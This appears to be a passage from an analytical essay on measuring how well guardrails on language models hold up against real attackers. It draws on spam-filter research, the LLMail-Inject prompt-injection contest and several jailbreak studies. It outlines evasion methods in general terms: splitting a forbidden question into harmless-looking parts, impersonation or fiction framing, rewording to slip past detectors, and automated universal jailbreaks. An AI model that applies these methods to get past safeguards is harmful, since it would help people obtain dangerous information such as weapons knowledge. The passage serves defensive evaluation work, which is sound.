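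The judge that grades the answers can also inflate a guardrail's score. If the guardrail works much like the judge, both will tend to miss the same harmful answers, and the guardrail will score well without being effective. If they are the same model, the guardrail gets a perfect score by definition.

Rando and colleagues also argue that an attacker can split a forbidden question into parts that look harmless. A list of forbidden answers is then not enough to decide which parts the model should refuse. They raise this in reply to the view that jailbreaks are easier to define than older problems because a model should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the context.

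Disagreement about what a guardrail should block is greatest in legitimate science. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Such research can also have peaceful purposes, so two experts might disagree about whether a guardrail should have stopped it. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. Safeguards had also blocked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The right decision can depend on who is asking, which a label based only on the text leaves out.

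In the LLMail-Inject contest, the email assistant was easier to judge by its actions than by the emails it received. A program could check whether the assistant had sent the specified message, but many attacks resembled ordinary business mail. A request to send a confirmation to a certain address, for example, is harmless from the user but an attack from a stranger. Detectors that classified the text caught only 60–68% of attacks, although a language model prompted to look for them caught 99.4%.

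### Who updates faster

Stein and colleagues divide the contest into four phases. An attack runs undetected, the defender detects it and prepares a response, the response works, and finally the attacker notices and changes the attack. The defender tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. Speed can matter more than accuracy, so Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false alarm rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

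AI companies can also retrain a guardrail quickly and update it for all users at once. This helps against fraudsters, who need a technique to keep working for weeks. But Facebook also made its responses last by using features that were hard for attackers to change, such as their network addresses. A guardrail that examines only the conversation depends on wording, which attackers can change with almost no effort. Attackers can also switch to another company's model, as Timm and colleagues point out.

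After the first phase of the LLMail-Inject contest, the organisers strengthened their defences, partly by blocking reworded versions of earlier attacks. The second phase produced fewer successful attacks. But it also used different tasks and had only a quarter as many attempts, so the drop doesn't show how much the stronger defences helped.

Gilmer and colleagues explain that the order of moves matters because attacks chosen before the defender builds the filter form a stable pattern that the filter can learn. Attacks designed around the finished filter have no such pattern. Spam filters usually see part of a campaign before they have to stop the rest, so the defender moves second. In the weapon case, the attacker may already have what they need after the first successful attack. The guardrail therefore has to stop attacks that nobody has seen yet, and fast retraining doesn't help with those.

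### From the judged item to the harm

A spam message contains the advertisement, so blocking the message blocks the harm. Gilmer and colleagues call the advertisement a payload, and the spammer can write anything that still delivers it. A scam message from a chatbot is almost a payload, but it does no damage until the fraudster sends it, and the recipient's spam filter may still stop it.

An email agent's guardrail may check the incoming message, but the harm comes from what the agent does next. The LLMail-Inject contest produced 208,095 different prompts. About 29,000 got the agent to take the forbidden action, and only about 3,000 of those also evaded the defences. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the attacks their detectors caught would have triggered the action much more often than those they missed. Disguising an attack from the detector apparently made it less likely to work on the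 agent.

A miss rate based on emails can make an agent's defences look worse than they are if the missed emails are less likely to work than the caught ones. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 attack emails. If 30% of the caught emails would have led the agent to take a harmful action, and 5% of the missed ones do, the detector stops 18 harmful actions and lets 2 through. Its miss rate is 40% for attack emails but 10% for harmful actions.

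For weapons, counting the answers a guardrail misses can overstate or understate the risk. One missed answer may be useless without dozens of others, plus materials and laboratory skill. But an attacker can also assemble a plan from answers that the guardrail correctly judged harmless one by one, which testers can detect only if they score whole conversations or projects.

### Do testers attack as real attackers do?

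All six premises are about real attackers, but most measurements come from researchers who imitate them. In the years before 2018, research on fooling classifiers often involved changing images too slightly for people to notice. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign doesn't need such subtle changes, because they can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need invisible changes and found no convincing example.

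They asked researchers to state what the attacker wants, knows and can submit, which side moves first, and whether the contest repeats. They also suggested testing defences against an attacker who submits unmodified, ordinary items until the classifier gets one wrong. Many published defences had made this attack easier by increasing the error rate on ordinary items. The equivalent test for a guardrail is to ask forbidden questions plainly before trying more elaborate attacks.

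Many research attacks also rely on gradients, which show how small changes to an item would alter a model's output. Computing them requires access to the model's internals. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that a real attacker had used them. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 for which a security company's detector had given uncertain results. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the others used decades-old tricks.

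That collection may have excluded the best attackers, because the detector would have confidently classified a page that completely fooled it as harmless, leaving it out of the uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues leave open whether real attackers compute gradients, concluding, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Their evidence about the resources attackers need is more directly useful. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first, so a ranking by queries may be a poor measure of the time people spent. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

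Later work supports part of their argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detectors. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that attackers could run a similar search without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best.

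In a jailbreaking challenge analysed in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), people used automated attacks in 51 conversations and techniques based on impersonation or fiction in 696. The automated attacks succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 15.1% for impersonation or fiction, but the difference could be due to chance because so few conversations used automated attacks.

Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best attacks on language models often came from human experts and that automated searches couldn't find them. Later that year, people did better than automated search in a contest run by Nasr and colleagues, which supported this claim. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks. Testers now need both people and automated search, since unsophisticated attackers may soon have good search programs too.

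Rando and colleagues also complained that companies change closed systems without saying so, which makes results impossible to reproduce, and they recommended studying narrower problems with clear definitions. LLMail-Inject is a good example. Its organisers replayed the contest's attacks on Meta SecAlign, and 32% succeeded, compared with under 5% on earlier benchmarks. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with attacks aimed at that model. The comparison is only rough because the tests used different tasks. It suggests that recorded attacks from people who were adapting to other defences are a much better test than old templates, but still a poor substitute for attacks aimed at the model being tested.

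### Which measurements survive

If a premise fails, some methods from spam research stop working and others need only a change in what they count:

| Premise that fails | What no longer works | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn whether they got through | Treating effort in a test with full feedback as a typical attacker's effort | The same test as a low estimate, and a second test with less feedback |
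| Harm adds up | Average miss rate and average cost per success | Chance that a specified attacker succeeds within a stated budget |
| Users supply labels | Miss rates based on user reports | Planted attacks, and random audits if misuse is common enough |
| People agree on what is harmful | One overall miss rate, and comparisons between studies with different rules | Separate rates for each category under published rules |
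| Defender updates faster | Online evaluation that lets the filter learn from each attack before the next | Tests on new kinds of attack before any update |
| The judged item does the harm | Miss rate per message | Share of harmful actions or whole tasks that attackers complete |

The false alarm rate carries over best, because real traffic gives a good estimate of it in all three cases. The exception is work such as disease research, where people disagree about what counts as a false alarm.

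An operator fighting bulk fraud can use most of the methods developed for spam once it has labels from victims. Replays remain useful for an email agent if testers count the agent's actions and also attack the current version directly. For the person seeking a weapon, no method reliably estimates the miss rate in real use. Testers can estimate how much time, money and skill someone would need to get a complete set of working instructions, but only for the kinds of attack they can think of or automate.
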